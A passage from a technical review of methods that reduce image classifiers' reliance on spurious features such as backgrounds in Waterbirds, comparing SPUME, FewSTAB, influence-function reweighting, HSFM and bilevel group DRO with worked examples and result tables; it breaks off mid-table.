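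Because SPUME draws the attributes of each class separately, chance decides which case a task falls into. Let $u$ be the probability that a drawn word selects images with the class's unusual background (water for landbirds, land for waterbirds). For simplicity, suppose that $u$ is the same for both classes, that the draws are independent, and that all images with a given word share a background. A query image falls in the third row if both classes have their usual background in the support set and the query image has its unusual one, or the other way round. The probability is

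$$(1-u)^2u + u^2(1-u) = u(1-u).$$

By the same reasoning, the second row has a probability of $2u(1-u)$, and the first row has the remaining probability. The third row accounts for fewer than 5% of the query images at $u = 0.05$, 16% at $u = 0.2$, and a maximum of 25% at $u = 0.5$. For comparison, when the images are chosen randomly, about 5% of a task's query images come from the two minority groups.

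The attribute-based tasks thus penalise reliance on the background more often than random tasks do, even though most of their query images don't penalise it strongly. Much of this comes from drawing words rather than images, since a word that appears in 15 captions can be drawn as easily as one that appears in 1,000. The scores favour words for rare backgrounds and raise $u$ further, which helps until $u$ reaches one half. Beyond that, the tasks increasingly show landbirds on water and waterbirds on land in both sets, and a classifier can exploit this reversed correlation just as well. In the four-word example above, $u$ is about 0.94 for waterbirds, and if it were the same for landbirds, the share in the third row would fall back to about 6%. The real Waterbirds list has 144 words, many of which don't describe backgrounds, so its $u$ is probably far lower.

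Pairing attributes differently would produce the third case deliberately. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024) did this in *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers*, but to test classifiers instead of training them. Their benchmark, FewSTAB, gives each class in the support set its own attribute and excludes images that also have another class's attribute. If the support set ties vases to blue and bowls to green, the query set shows green vases. They tested ten few-shot methods on photographs from ImageNet, comparing accuracy on the worst class in each of these tasks with the same measure on random tasks.

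| How FewSTAB chose the query images | Average drop in worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|
| Without their own class's support attribute | 5.13 points |
| The same, and with another class's support attribute | 13.30 points |
| The same, and with as few other common attributes as possible | 15.05 points |

SPUME ensures that a class's query images lack the spurious attribute of its support images, but they have the other class's attribute only by chance. FewSTAB's rule requires both. If the support vases are blue, a query vase of another colour has little effect on the accuracy of a classifier that relies on colour, unless it has the bowls' colour. If a larger drop in accuracy at test time means a stronger penalty in training, SPUME could gain from FewSTAB's rule. For instance, it could use landbirds with "forest" as support images and landbirds with "lake" as query images, and do the reverse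 for waterbirds. Such tasks need enough images of unusual combinations, however, and when FewSTAB runs out of them, it too requires only that query images lack their own class's support attribute.

The benchmark also shows that meta-learning on random tasks does not remove reliance on spurious attributes. With five support images per class, the worst-class accuracy of prototypical networks, the few-shot method closest to SPUME's centroid classifier, fell from 52.0% on random tasks to 32.1% on FewSTAB's tasks. With one support image per class, it fell less, from 22.0% to 14.0%. Zheng and colleagues explain that a single image cannot establish a spurious correlation. Averaging several images cancels their differences and leaves what they share, including the attribute, so the centroids SPUME computes from ten images per class should clearly reflect the chosen attributes.

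Even a task in the third row doesn't require full invariance. The query bird is classified correctly as soon as $b$ is below 1, and the loss soon becomes too small to matter as $b$ falls further. At $\tau = 5$, the loss drops below 0.01 once $b$ is below about 0.61. At $\tau = 50$, the threshold is about 0.96, where the background still counts for nearly as much as the shape. In both cases the classifier tolerates the backgrounds it has seen, with a larger margin when the scale is smaller.

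All of this assumes that the training set contains some birds on unusual backgrounds. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) includes a version of Waterbirds in which every training image has its usual background. In that version, $u$ is zero, and no choice of captioned words can produce a task that contradicts the correlation. ERM's worst-group accuracy falls from 64.9% on the ordinary version to 46.4% on this one. LfF, which also depends on exceptions in the training data, drops from 79.1% to 61.5%.

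### How much each component contributes

Zheng and colleagues measured SPUME's components by adding them one at a time on Waterbirds.

| Training | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Gain over the row above (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.4 | |
| ERM with a cosine head | 75.5 | 9.1 |
| Meta-learning on random tasks | 78.7 | 3.2 |
| Attribute-based tasks, constant score | 85.1 | 6.4 |
| Full method | 85.7 (BLIP), 85.9 (ViT-GPT2) | 0.6, 0.8 |

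The largest gain comes from the cosine head, which needs neither attributes nor tasks and accounts for nearly half of the 19.3 points between ERM and the full method with BLIP. An ordinary last layer computes dot products, so it can favour a class through a longer weight vector or a larger constant term. Because waterbirds are the rarer class, favouring "landbird" when the image is ambiguous, as a waterbird on land often is, can lower the average loss. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the length of the vectors, which removes one way of favouring a class. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, but it does show that comparing SPUME with plain ERM greatly overstates the effect of SPUME's tasks.

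The full method gains 7.0 points over random tasks, and 6.4 of those come from choosing the images by attribute. In the constant-score row, every attribute is equally likely to be drawn, so the tasks depend on the captions but not on the classifier's errors. The spuriousness score adds the other 0.6 points with BLIP, which is about four images in a test group of 642 waterbirds. Each result averages only three training runs, so the score may have no effect on this dataset.

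This result is surprising for a spuriousness-aware method, but it agrees with the calculation above. Drawing words with equal probability already overrepresents the rare backgrounds, so scores that favour them further can help only a little. Some of the high scores also belong to words that describe a handful of images or the bird itself. The scores might matter more on CelebA, where the list has more than twice as many words and a uniform draw would build more tasks from irrelevant ones, but Zheng and colleagues ran this experiment only on Waterbirds.

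The evidence is better for the step from random to attribute-based tasks. If the worst group has 642 images and the two classifiers' errors are independent, the 6.4-point gain from 78.7% to 85.1% has a standard error of 2.1 points, so it is about three standard errors. The 3.2-point gain from random tasks is less certain, at 1.4 standard errors. A small gain from random tasks would not be unusual, since Chen and colleagues found in few-shot learning that a further stage of meta-learning raised a trained classifier's accuracy from 77.8% to 79.3% on one dataset with five support images per class and left it at 83.7% on another.

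Some of the 3.2 points may come from class balancing rather than meta-learning. SPUME's tasks contain equal numbers of images from each class, while ERM trains on more than three landbirds for every waterbird. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), sampling the classes equally raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 85.5% to 86.1% on Waterbirds and from 79.7% to 82.9% on CelebA. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compares balancing by discarding images, repeating them and weighting their losses, and finds dramatic differences in worst-group accuracy on both datasets for ERM and DFR, with almost no effect on average accuracy. A row for ERM with a cosine head and balanced classes would have isolated the tasks' contribution.

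Ordinary training (ERM) reached 85.5% after Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings and chose both the settings and the epoch by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. This made it about as accurate on Waterbirds as the full SPUME method, without captions or tasks. Without the group labels, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points on average over their four datasets. SPUME's main practical attraction is that it reaches its accuracy on Waterbirds without any group labels.

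### What the captions contribute

BLIP and ViT-GPT2 were trained on far more images than Waterbirds contains, so SPUME's gains might come from that broader training. Zheng and colleagues ran two controls to check this.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.4 | 45.7 |
| ERM that also predicts the attributes | 71.7 | 47.2 |
| BLIP classifying the images itself | 1.17 | 29.71 |

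In the first control, the network learned to predict the attributes in an image's caption alongside its class, so the captions acted as a regulariser. This raised worst-group accuracy by 5.3 points on Waterbirds and by 1.5 on CelebA. The CelebA gain is smaller than the sampling error, and both gains are far smaller than those from the full caption-based methods. The small gains are unsurprising, because a network that has to predict "water" must represent the background well, and this training does not stop it from using the background to predict the class.

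In the second control, BLIP did worse than the trained classifiers. On Waterbirds, it misclassified almost every image in one group, where guessing would have been right half the time. "Waterbird" and "landbird" are categories made up for the dataset, and a model whose training data seldom included the words may well rely on the background or give nearly every image the same label. So BLIP cannot have passed correct class predictions on to SPUME, but it did supply a way to sort images by background, which requires much less knowledge of birds.

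Neither control shows that meta-learning is the best use of the captions. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, LBC, which uses the same score without building tasks, did 1.4 points better than SPUME on Waterbirds, though the difference was within the spread between runs. Much of the benefit probably comes from showing the network unusual combinations more often, and several training procedures can do that.

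The captioners BLIP and ViT-GPT2 lead to almost the same accuracy on Waterbirds, although they find quite different words. When Zheng and colleagues compared the attributes the two found on a dataset of bird photographs, ViT-GPT2 scored 70.1% with BLIP's attributes taken as the truth, and BLIP scored 59.3% with ViT-GPT2's. FewSTAB still ranked the ten few-shot methods almost identically with either captioner. Training the classifier and ranking the methods both need only words that separate the images of a class into sets with different backgrounds, and many vocabularies can do this when the background is a lake or a forest. The similar results do not show that the word lists are complete, because both captioners could overlook the same cue.

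### Spuriousness scores before and after training

The classifier's spuriousness scores are the most direct evidence of whether it relies less on the detected attributes. Zheng and colleagues found that these scores generally fell after SPUME training, but rose for some class–attribute pairs on CelebA.

An attribute's score can rise even if the classifier has not started to rely on that attribute. Suppose the classifier is right on 98% of the non-blond people whose captions contain some word and on 96% of those whose captions lack it, which gives a score of 0.02. After training, it recognises more blond men but also mistakes more people with light brown hair for blond, and the two accuracies drop to 94% and 85%. The score is now 0.10, even if the classifier has only moved its boundary between blond and non-blond. This could also explain the rise in LBC's scores for the non-blond class.

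A less favourable explanation is that training replaced one shortcut with another. This could happen when SPUME trains on CelebA, because "blonde" is among the high-scoring words for non-blond people. When a task uses that word to select the non-blond support images, the non-blond centroid is computed from people with light hair and moves close to the blond centroid. Hair colour then separates the two classes poorly, and the feature extractor can lower the loss by using whatever else differs between the support images, possibly including gender. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish a moved boundary from a new shortcut, but comparing the accuracies behind each score on images outside the training set would help.

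Falling scores need the same caution as with LBC, because they are computed on training images, and SPUME shows some of those images to the network very often. A full run on Waterbirds draws 160,000 waterbird images from a pool of 1,113. If a fifth of the draws were waterbirds on land, each of the 56 images in that group would appear about 570 times, compared with 100 times in 100 epochs of ordinary training. Memorisation cannot fully explain the lower scores on Waterbirds, however, because worst-group *test* accuracy also rose, and memorising training images would not have helped with new ones.

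## Meta-learning across domains or against a held-out set

SPUME's outer step measures the loss on query images chosen by their captions and adjusts the feature extractor. Other methods also have an inner and an outer step but need no captions. Their outer step measures the loss on a different *domain* (a source of images, such as one hospital or one camera) or on a held-out set. In several of them, the outer step adjusts the weights or feature vectors of the training images, or the settings of group DRO, instead of the network.

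### Tasks built from labelled domains

Li and colleagues introduced MLDG (meta-learning for domain generalisation) in *Learning to Generalize* (2017). It requires a domain label for every training image. As *Sequential Learning for Domain Generalization* (2020) describes the algorithm, each iteration sets aside one domain at random, takes a gradient step on the others and measures the loss on the set-aside domain after that step. If $F$ is the loss on the other domains and $G$ the loss on the set-aside one, MLDG minimises

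$$F(\theta) + \beta\, G(\theta - \alpha \nabla F(\theta)).$$

*Domain Generalization with Pseudo-Domain Label for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2021) expands the second term for a small step size $\alpha$, which gives approximately

$$F(\theta) + \beta\, G(\theta) - \alpha\beta\, \nabla F(\theta)\cdot\nabla G(\theta).$$

The last term favours parameters at which a step that helps one domain also helps another. Without it, this would be ordinary training on all domains.

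In a simple example, a linear classifier is trained on two collections of bird photographs using two features, the bird's shape and the background, each ±1. The background matches the class in 90% of collection A and 20% of collection B. Starting from zero weights, the downhill direction of the logistic loss is (0.5, 0.4) for A and (0.5, −0.3) for B, and their dot product is 0.25 − 0.12 = 0.13. A step on A lowers the loss on B through the shape and raises it through the background, so MLDG pushes the classifier towards the shape. If the background matched the class in 80% of B as well, the dot product would be 0.25 + 0.12 = 0.37, and MLDG would push the classifier towards both features.

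The domains therefore have to differ in how the background correlates with the class, not just in the backgrounds themselves. Suppose Waterbirds is split into a land domain and a water domain. A step on the land images can make "landbird" more likely by raising the background weight and lowering the constant term by the same amount. On the water images the two changes cancel, so the loss there doesn't penalise the larger background weight. In this linear model, the background and the constant term together contribute zero to the dot product, whatever the weights are. Such a split would also need the same labels as group DRO.

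*Sequential Learning for Domain Generalization* points out that the obvious baseline of pooling all domains and training normally often outperforms earlier published methods when the network is deep. The face anti-spoofing method assigns pseudo-domain labels to training data that lacks domain labels.

*Adaptive Risk Minimization* (2020), by Zhang and colleagues, trains a network to adapt to a new domain from unlabelled images. The inner step adapts the network to a batch from one domain without using the labels. The outer step computes the adapted network's loss using the labels, then adjusts both the starting weights and the adaptation procedure. At test time the method needs several images from the same domain. Group DRO, a baseline in the paper's experiments, classifies each image separately, so any difference in performance between the two methods also reflects the value of seeing other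 test images. On Waterbirds, a test batch from one location might reveal that the background is land, but the network would still have to recognise the bird.

### Learning a weight for each training image

JTT gives extra weight to images that a first network misclassified. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren et al., 2018) describes two opposite approaches to hard examples. Boosting, hard example mining and focal loss give them more weight, as JTT does, while robust losses and self-paced learning give them less, since they may be mislabelled. A waterbird on land and a mislabelled landbird can have the same high loss, so the training loss alone isn't enough to choose between the two approaches. Ren and colleagues use a small held-out set and increase an image's weight if doing so lowers the held-out loss.

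*Meta-Weight-Net* (2019) learns a rule for the weights. According to *CMW-Net* (2022), it uses a small network that maps an image's training loss to a weight. The outer step adjusts this network to lower the main classifier's loss on a small set with clean labels and balanced classes. The learned rule can favour hard or easy examples, depending on the data. But two images with the same loss always get the same weight, so the rule can't separate the waterbird on land from the mislabelled landbird when their losses are equal. *CMW-Net* makes the rule depend on the class too, which doesn't help when both images are labelled "waterbird".

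MAPLE, from *Model Agnostic Sample Reweighting for Out-of-Distribution Learning* (2023), learns a weight for each image. The inner level trains the network on the weighted images, and the outer level adjusts the weights. The paper argues that this is less prone to overfitting because there are far fewer image weights than network parameters. Waterbirds requires 4,795 weights, while a ResNet-50 has more than 20 million parameters.

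### The gradient for one image's weight

To change the weights, the outer level has to know how the held-out loss responds to each of them. Let $w_i$ be the weight of training image $i$, $\ell_i$ its loss and $\Omega$ a penalty on large parameters. The inner level finds the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise $\sum_i w_i \ell_i(\theta) + \Omega(\theta)$. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

$$\sum_j w_j \nabla \ell_j(\theta^*) + \nabla\Omega(\theta^*) = 0.$$

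This remains true when $w_i$ changes slightly, because $\theta^*$ moves along with it. Differentiating with respect to $w_i$ gives

$$\nabla \ell_i(\theta^*) + H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dw_i} = 0,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the inner objective. Solving for $d\theta^*/dw_i$ and applying the chain rule to the held-out loss $L$ gives

$$\frac{dL}{dw_i} = -\nabla L(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\theta^*).$$

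This expression is known as the *influence function*. If it is negative, more weight on image $i$ lowers the held-out loss.

Computing $H^{-1}$ for a whole network takes too much computation. *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that MAPLE considers only the last training step, which amounts to leaving $H^{-1}$ out. This leaves the dot product of two gradients, as in MLDG. The difference is that MLDG adjusts the network to make the gradients agree, while MAPLE gives more weight to the images whose gradients already do.

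A small example shows how the weights of training images change. Suppose the shape feature is ±1, the background feature is ±2, and the background matches the class in 95% of the training images. A logistic regression without a constant term and with penalty $0.05\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ then learns coefficients of 1.01 for the shape and 0.76 for the background. A held-out waterbird on land has features (1, −2) and a score of −0.52, so the classifier mistakes it for a landbird. The table gives the derivative of that image's loss with respect to the weight of each of four possible training images.

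| Training image | Features | Dot product only | With the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on water | (−1, 2) | −1.97 | −10.0 |
| Waterbird on water | (1, 2) | +0.14 | +0.23 |
| Waterbird by a small pond | (1, 1) | +0.09 | −0.24 |
| Waterbird on land, mislabelled "landbird" | (1, −2) | +1.17 | +5.96 |

The image of a landbird on water gains training weight, even though the held-out image shows a waterbird, because the bird doesn't match the background in either image. If the weights of all training images sum to 1, raising this image's weight by 0.01 lowers the held-out loss from 0.99 to about 0.89. The ordinary image of a waterbird on water loses training weight because it increases the classifier's weight on the background too much. Its effect is small because the classifier already classifies it correctly with high confidence.

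The two versions give opposite signs for the waterbird by a pond. A single gradient step on this image would raise the shape and background weights equally, which increases the loss on the held-out image because its background feature is larger. When the classifier is refitted, the many ordinary images constrain the background weight, so upweighting the pond image raises the shape weight about four times as much as the background weight. The held-out loss then falls, so an algorithm that leaves out the Hessian would discard a useful image.

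### Group-robust reweighting by influence functions

Qiao and colleagues make the exact calculation affordable by restricting it to the last layer, as DFR does. Their method, GSR (group-robust sample reweighting), works as follows:

1. Set aside a random part of the training images, for example 10%, and train the network with ERM on the rest until convergence.
2. Freeze the feature extractor, and divide the group-labelled validation set into a *target* half and a half for choosing the model.
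3. Fit the last layer to the set-aside training images with their current weights.
4. Measure the loss of each group on the target half, and compute the influence of every set-aside image on every group.
5. Combine the influences, giving more weight to groups with a high loss by the same kind of multiplicative update as group DRO. Adjust the image weights accordingly, replace negative weights with zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1.
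6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, keeping the layer with the best worst-group result on the other half.

The set-aside images don't need group labels. With a cross-entropy loss and an $\ell_2$ penalty, the last-layer problem has a single minimum and an invertible Hessian, so the formula applies exactly. Setting the images aside in step 1 matters because the weights would have little left to change if the network had already fitted those images.

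| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 70.0 |
| MAPLE | 91.7 | 88.0 | 72.7 | 64.1 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| GSR without the Hessian | 87.5 | 86.3 | 74.7 | 68.9 |
| GSR | 92.9 | 87.0 | 78.5 | 71.7 |

CivilComments is a dataset of online comments that the classifier has to label as toxic or non-toxic. GSR's average over the four datasets is 1.0 point above DFR's, but the whole advantage comes from the two text datasets. Of the image datasets, GSR equals DFR on Waterbirds and scores 1.3 points lower on CelebA, a difference smaller than the sampling error for 180 blond men.

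The Waterbirds result is still striking because GSR fits its last layer to a random tenth of the training set, which contains only about six waterbirds on land and 18 landbirds on water. DFR fits the layer to a balanced validation set with 133 images from each group. It seems that a few rare images with suitable weights can be enough when the features are already good.

Including the Hessian adds 5.4 points on Waterbirds and 0.7 on CelebA. MAPLE also omits the Hessian and still reaches 91.7% on Waterbirds, but MAPLE retrains the whole network, so the omission may do less harm in that setting.

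The learned weights generally rise for minority groups and fall for majority groups with a spurious correlation. They end up unequal across groups and vary widely within each group. The five Waterbirds images with the highest weights all come from minority groups, and one of them has a background that mixes land and water. A method that balances groups by label would have to treat that background as either land or water.

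When Qiao and colleagues changed up to 40% of the class labels in the set-aside images, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, and nearly all minority images with wrong labels ended up with weights close to zero. The last row of the toy table shows the same effect. However, an ordinary landbird on land with the wrong label "waterbird" has a derivative of −2.9 in the toy model and gains weight, because the label also contradicts the background.

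Meta-learning can overfit the held-out loss. Qiao and colleagues found that using the same held-out images to adjust the sample weights and choose the model leads to overfitting, even though the last layer never trains on those images directly. Searching over sample weights instead of network parameters reduces this risk, as the MAPLE paper argues, but doesn't remove it.

### HSFM: changing the features of the support images

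Reweighting can only use the images that exist. HSFM, the method of Yazdan Parast and colleagues, instead changes the feature vectors of a small support set until a classifier trained on them does well on the validation images with the highest losses. It starts from an ERM network with a frozen feature extractor:

1. Draw a class-balanced support set from the training images and compute its feature vectors $h_i$.
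2. For each class, find the validation images with the highest losses. Together they form the hard set $Q$.
3. Train the last layer on the support vectors for $T$ gradient steps, which gives weights $W'$ and a constant term $b'$.
4. Measure the loss on the hard set,

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{out}} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{j \in Q} \ell(W' q_j + b',\, y_j),$$

   where $q_j$ is the feature vector of hard image $j$. Differentiate back through the $T$ steps, and move the support vectors so that this loss falls.
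5. After several such moves, train the actual last layer on the new support vectors for $T$ steps. Then find a new hard set and continue.

On Waterbirds, the support set has 16 images per class and the hard set has 64, with $T = 15$ and 40 rounds. After ERM training, the whole procedure takes 1.43 minutes on one GPU.

In the two-feature example, if the hard set consists of waterbirds on land, with features (1, −2), and landbirds on water, with features (−1, 2), its loss falls when the last layer relies more on the shape and less on the background. Training on a waterbird pushes the layer roughly in the direction of that waterbird's own features, so the outer step moves an ordinary support waterbird's vector from (1, 2) towards (1, −2), or from water towards land. When Yazdan Parast and colleagues passed the changed vectors to an image generator, the pictures of waterbirds on water turned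 into waterbirds on land, and the landbirds moved from land to water.

The HSFM experiments used four datasets with spurious correlations. Dominoes consists of artificial images that show a car or truck (the class) above a handwritten 0 or 1 (the spurious attribute). MetaShift is the cat-and-dog dataset with shelves in its test photographs.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | Dominoes |
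|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.6 | 30.6 | 64.1 | 78.6 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 66.0 | – |
| DFR | 92.3 | 88.3 | 72.8 | 90.0 |
| HSFM | 93.1 | 89.2 | 77.2 | 90.4 |

HSFM improves greatly on ERM, but its lead over DFR is below one point on three of the datasets, which is less than the sampling error of the smallest test groups. On MetaShift the lead is 4.4 points, with a standard error of about 3 points for each score. DFR probably does less well there because it trains directly on the validation set, which has only 81 images. DDB, which creates new training images with a diffusion model, reaches 81.2% on MetaShift.

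HSFM's accuracy on Waterbirds drops sharply with $T = 1$ or $T = 5$ steps, while values of 10 or more work well. Yazdan Parast and colleagues conclude that too few steps give an unreliable signal. But $T$ also sets how long the actual last layer trains. Over 40 rounds, the layer gets 600 steps with $T = 15$ but only 40 with $T = 1$. The learning rate is 0.00005, so with a small $T$ the layer may have stayed close to the ERM solution. Varying the number of steps used for the signal separately from the number used to train the layer would show which matters.

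Concentrating on hard images doesn't always help. On CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species with no planted spurious attribute, HSFM scores 72.8% starting from the ERM network and 72.9% starting from ImageNet features, compared with 75.0% for ERM. It does better than ERM on two similar datasets, scoring 85.1% against 84.0% on car models and 97.3% against 91.1% on flowers. The hardest images in such datasets may be unusual or ambiguous rather than exceptions to a shortcut, and changing the classifier to suit them can then make it less accurate on the others.

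### Group information in an unlabelled validation set

HSFM chooses its hard images without group labels, but the validation sets of these benchmarks carry group information through their composition.

| Dataset | Minority images | Share of training set | Share of validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Both groups with the unusual background | 5% | 50% |
| Dominoes | Both groups with the unusual digit | 10% | 50% |
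| MetaShift | Animals with shelves | 0% | 100% |
| CelebA (reduced training set) | Blond men | 2.9% | 0.9% |

Half of the 266 waterbirds in the Waterbirds validation set are on land, so all 64 waterbirds in a hard set could be on land. If the validation set had the training set's skew, only about 14 would be on land, and at least 50 of the 64 would be on water. The outer loss would then be a much weaker measure of reliance on the background. A team that sets aside part of its own skewed data would have this problem, so the Waterbirds and Dominoes results probably overstate how well the method would work for such a team.

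MetaShift's validation and test images share the same new background, shelves, so HSFM trains its last layer to work with shelves before it is tested on them.

CelebA is the exception because its validation set isn't enriched. Blond men make up about 6% of the blond people in both the training and validation sets. But the validation set is large enough to include 182 blond men. If the ERM network misclassifies them as often as it does in the test set, about 126 have high losses, enough to fill about half of the 256 places for blond people in the hard set. CelebA is therefore better evidence than Waterbirds that high losses can replace group labels in choosing the hard images, if enough rare images are available.

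### Learning group DRO's settings from validation data

Group DRO has settings of its own that someone has to choose, usually by training one network for each candidate value. Shen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems*, learn one of them during training. Their version of group DRO fits the last layer $W$ in the lower level by

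$$\min_W \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g^{\mathrm{train}}(W;\theta) - \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_g \left(q_g - \frac1G\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert W\rVert^2,$$

where $G$ is the number of groups, $\theta$ stands for the weights of the feature extractor and $q_g$ are the group weights, as before. The *robustness parameter* $\eta$ penalises unequal group weights. As $\eta$ grows, the group weights approach equality, while at zero all the weight goes to the worst group.

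For given losses, the best group weights are $q_g = \max(0,\, 1/G + L_g/\eta - \nu)$, where $\nu$ is chosen so that the weights sum to 1. In the earlier group DRO example, the four losses ranged from 0.05 for landbirds on land to 1.6 for waterbirds on land. With those losses and $\eta = 4$, waterbirds on land receive 47% of the weight. At $\eta = 1$, they receive 70%, landbirds on water receive 30%, and the two ordinary groups receive none.

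The upper level chooses $\eta$ and the feature extractor to minimise the worst-group loss on the validation set:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\eta \ge 0}\; \max_p \sum_g p_g L_g^{\mathrm{val}}(W;\theta) + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $W$ is a solution of the lower level and the weights $p_g$ again sum to 1. To avoid solving the lower level from scratch after every change, the algorithm adds a penalty for the distance between the current $W$ and $q$ and a true solution, and then updates everything together.

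| Dataset and $\ell_2$ penalty | Group DRO, worst group | Bilevel, worst group | Group DRO, average | Bilevel, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 0.0001 | 42.0 | 86.1 | 94.8 | 91.1 |
| CelebA, 0.1 | 85.4 | 87.5 | 93.7 | 90.3 |
| Waterbirds, 0.0001 | 76.5 | 83.6 | 97.3 | 90.1 |
| Waterbirds, 1.0 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 96.1 | 90.9 |

The gain is largest under the weak penalty, where group DRO stops making errors on the training set. Some validation examples are still misclassified at that point, so the validation loss can continue to guide the feature extractor. Under the strong penalty, the gain is only two to three points. The method's average accuracy is 5 to 7 points lower than group DRO's on Waterbirds, although Shen and colleagues describe it as close.

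The bilevel method also trains on more data in this comparison. It trains millions of feature extractor weights to reduce the loss on the group-labelled validation images, which group DRO uses only to choose a model. Adding some of these images to group DRO's training set and keeping the rest for model selection would have separated the effect of the bilevel structure from the effect of the extra images.

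In September 2026, Shen and colleagues extended the idea in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*. One extension, Bi-HDRO, also learns the radii of hierarchical DRO. The other, Bi-PG-DRO, is for training sets without group labels and learns the soft group assignments of PG-DRO. The lower level uses PG-DRO's group losses, and $\phi$ stands for the parameters of its group predictor. The upper level now minimises

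$$\max_p \sum_g p_g L_g^{\mathrm{val}}(W;\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{tr}}\,\Vert\,\pi_\phi)$$

over $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\eta$. Here $\pi_{\mathrm{tr}}$ holds the group proportions estimated from a small labelled sample, $\pi_\phi$ the proportions that the predictor assigns, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the two differ. The last term stops the predictor from placing nearly every image in one group. Nothing in this objective asks the predictor to be right about individual images. Without the KL term its accuracy is in fact poor, yet worst-group validation accuracy suffers much less.

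The experiments use three datasets that change the minority group between training and testing. In shifted CelebA, blond men wear glasses only in the test set. In shifted CMNIST, a set of coloured digits, the minority digits are upright in training but lie on their side in the validation and test sets.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Shifted CMNIST | Shifted CelebA | Shifted CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
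| *Group labels for training* | | | |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 59.2 | 34.8 |
| Hierarchical DRO | 72.7 | 72.4 | 40.8 |
| Bilevel group DRO, no radii | 73.9 | 77.0 | 57.9 |
| Bi-HDRO, one radius per group | 74.2 | 82.8 | 57.4 |
| *Few group labels* | | | |
| SSA | 70.0 | 58.6 | 27.4 |
| PG-DRO | 64.3 | 66.7 | 16.1 |
| Bi-PG-DRO | 71.7 | 76.7 | 68.2 |

Most of Bi-HDRO's advantage over group DRO comes from its bilevel structure, which alone adds 17.8 points on shifted CelebA. Learning the radii adds another 5.8 points, but searching over a few fixed values of a common radius works about as well (82.5%). The test set contains 116 blond men, so the standard error at this accuracy is 3.5 points.

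The CelebA gain is the more convincing of the two image results. The CMNIST validation set contains the rotated digits, so the feature extractor learns from examples of the shift it is tested on. The CelebA validation set contains no blond men with glasses, yet the network handles them better. Bi-PG-DRO's result is also notable because it uses few labels. Shen and colleagues sample 15% of the CelebA validation set, which would contain about 26 blond men.

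Learning the settings should also save time, because it replaces a search over many runs. On shifted CelebA, Bi-HDRO takes 129 seconds, while one run of hierarchical DRO takes 3,145. On CMNIST, Bi-HDRO takes 6,674 seconds, while one run of hierarchical DRO takes 405. Shen and colleagues tuned hierarchical DRO over 16 combinations of settings, which would take about 6,500 seconds on CMNIST, so Bi-HDRO saves no time there.

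A theorem shows that tuning such settings continuously adds no more statistical error than searching over a grid. The error term grows with the number of learned settings relative to the size of the smallest validation group. With four groups, Bi-HDRO has six such settings in the theorem, few enough that the bound can be useful. The proof extends to the feature extractor's weights, but there are millions of those, so a few hundred validation images can hardly give a meaningful bound.

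The September paper leaves out Waterbirds because the dataset has labelling errors and a small training set, and because existing methods already reach high accuracies on it. The method's only Waterbirds results are in the earlier table.

### Conflicting gradients between groups

When the outer level measures a loss for each group, a change that lowers one group's loss can raise another's. *Fairness-Aware Meta-Learning via Nash Bargaining* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that such conflicts can make training unstable and reduce both accuracy and fairness.

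The two-feature example contains a conflict of this kind. Suppose for simplicity that the outer step adjusts the classifier's shape and background weights directly. The downhill direction for these weights, in that order, is (0.63, −1.25) for waterbirds on land and (0.07, 0.15) for waterbirds on water. Increasing the shape weight lowers the loss for both groups, but the background weight must decrease to help waterbirds on land and increase to help waterbirds on water. A step along the sum of the two directions, (0.70, −1.11), raises the loss of the waterbirds on water.

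Zeng and colleagues treat the groups as players in a bargaining game. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the agreement that maximises the product of the players' gains, so it avoids any agreement from which one player gains nothing. If a group's gain is the first-order fall in its loss, and the step has a fixed length, the solution for two groups lies halfway between their directions, regardless of the gradients' lengths. Here that direction is (1, 0), so the step raises the shape weight, leaves the background weight unchanged, and lowers both losses.

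Bargaining alone cannot guarantee high worst-group accuracy. It leads towards the *Pareto front*, the set of models that cannot improve for one group without getting worse for another, and a model on that front may still perform poorly on one group. Zeng and colleagues therefore use bargaining only in a first stage and optimise a chosen fairness goal in a second. They prove that the bargaining updates steadily reduce the validation loss, and test the method on six fairness datasets and two image classification tasks.

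GSR and bilevel group DRO instead handle the conflict by giving most of the weight to the groups with the highest loss, which can worsen performance on the other groups. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that GSR lowers average accuracy, and bilevel group DRO also lowers it on Waterbirds. A bargaining stage might reduce this drop when the same update direction improves all the groups, as in the example.

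### Explicit estimates and held-out loss

The methods differ in what their outer level measures and adjusts:

| Method | Outer level measures | Outer level adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| SPUME | Loss on images with other captioned attributes | Feature extractor |
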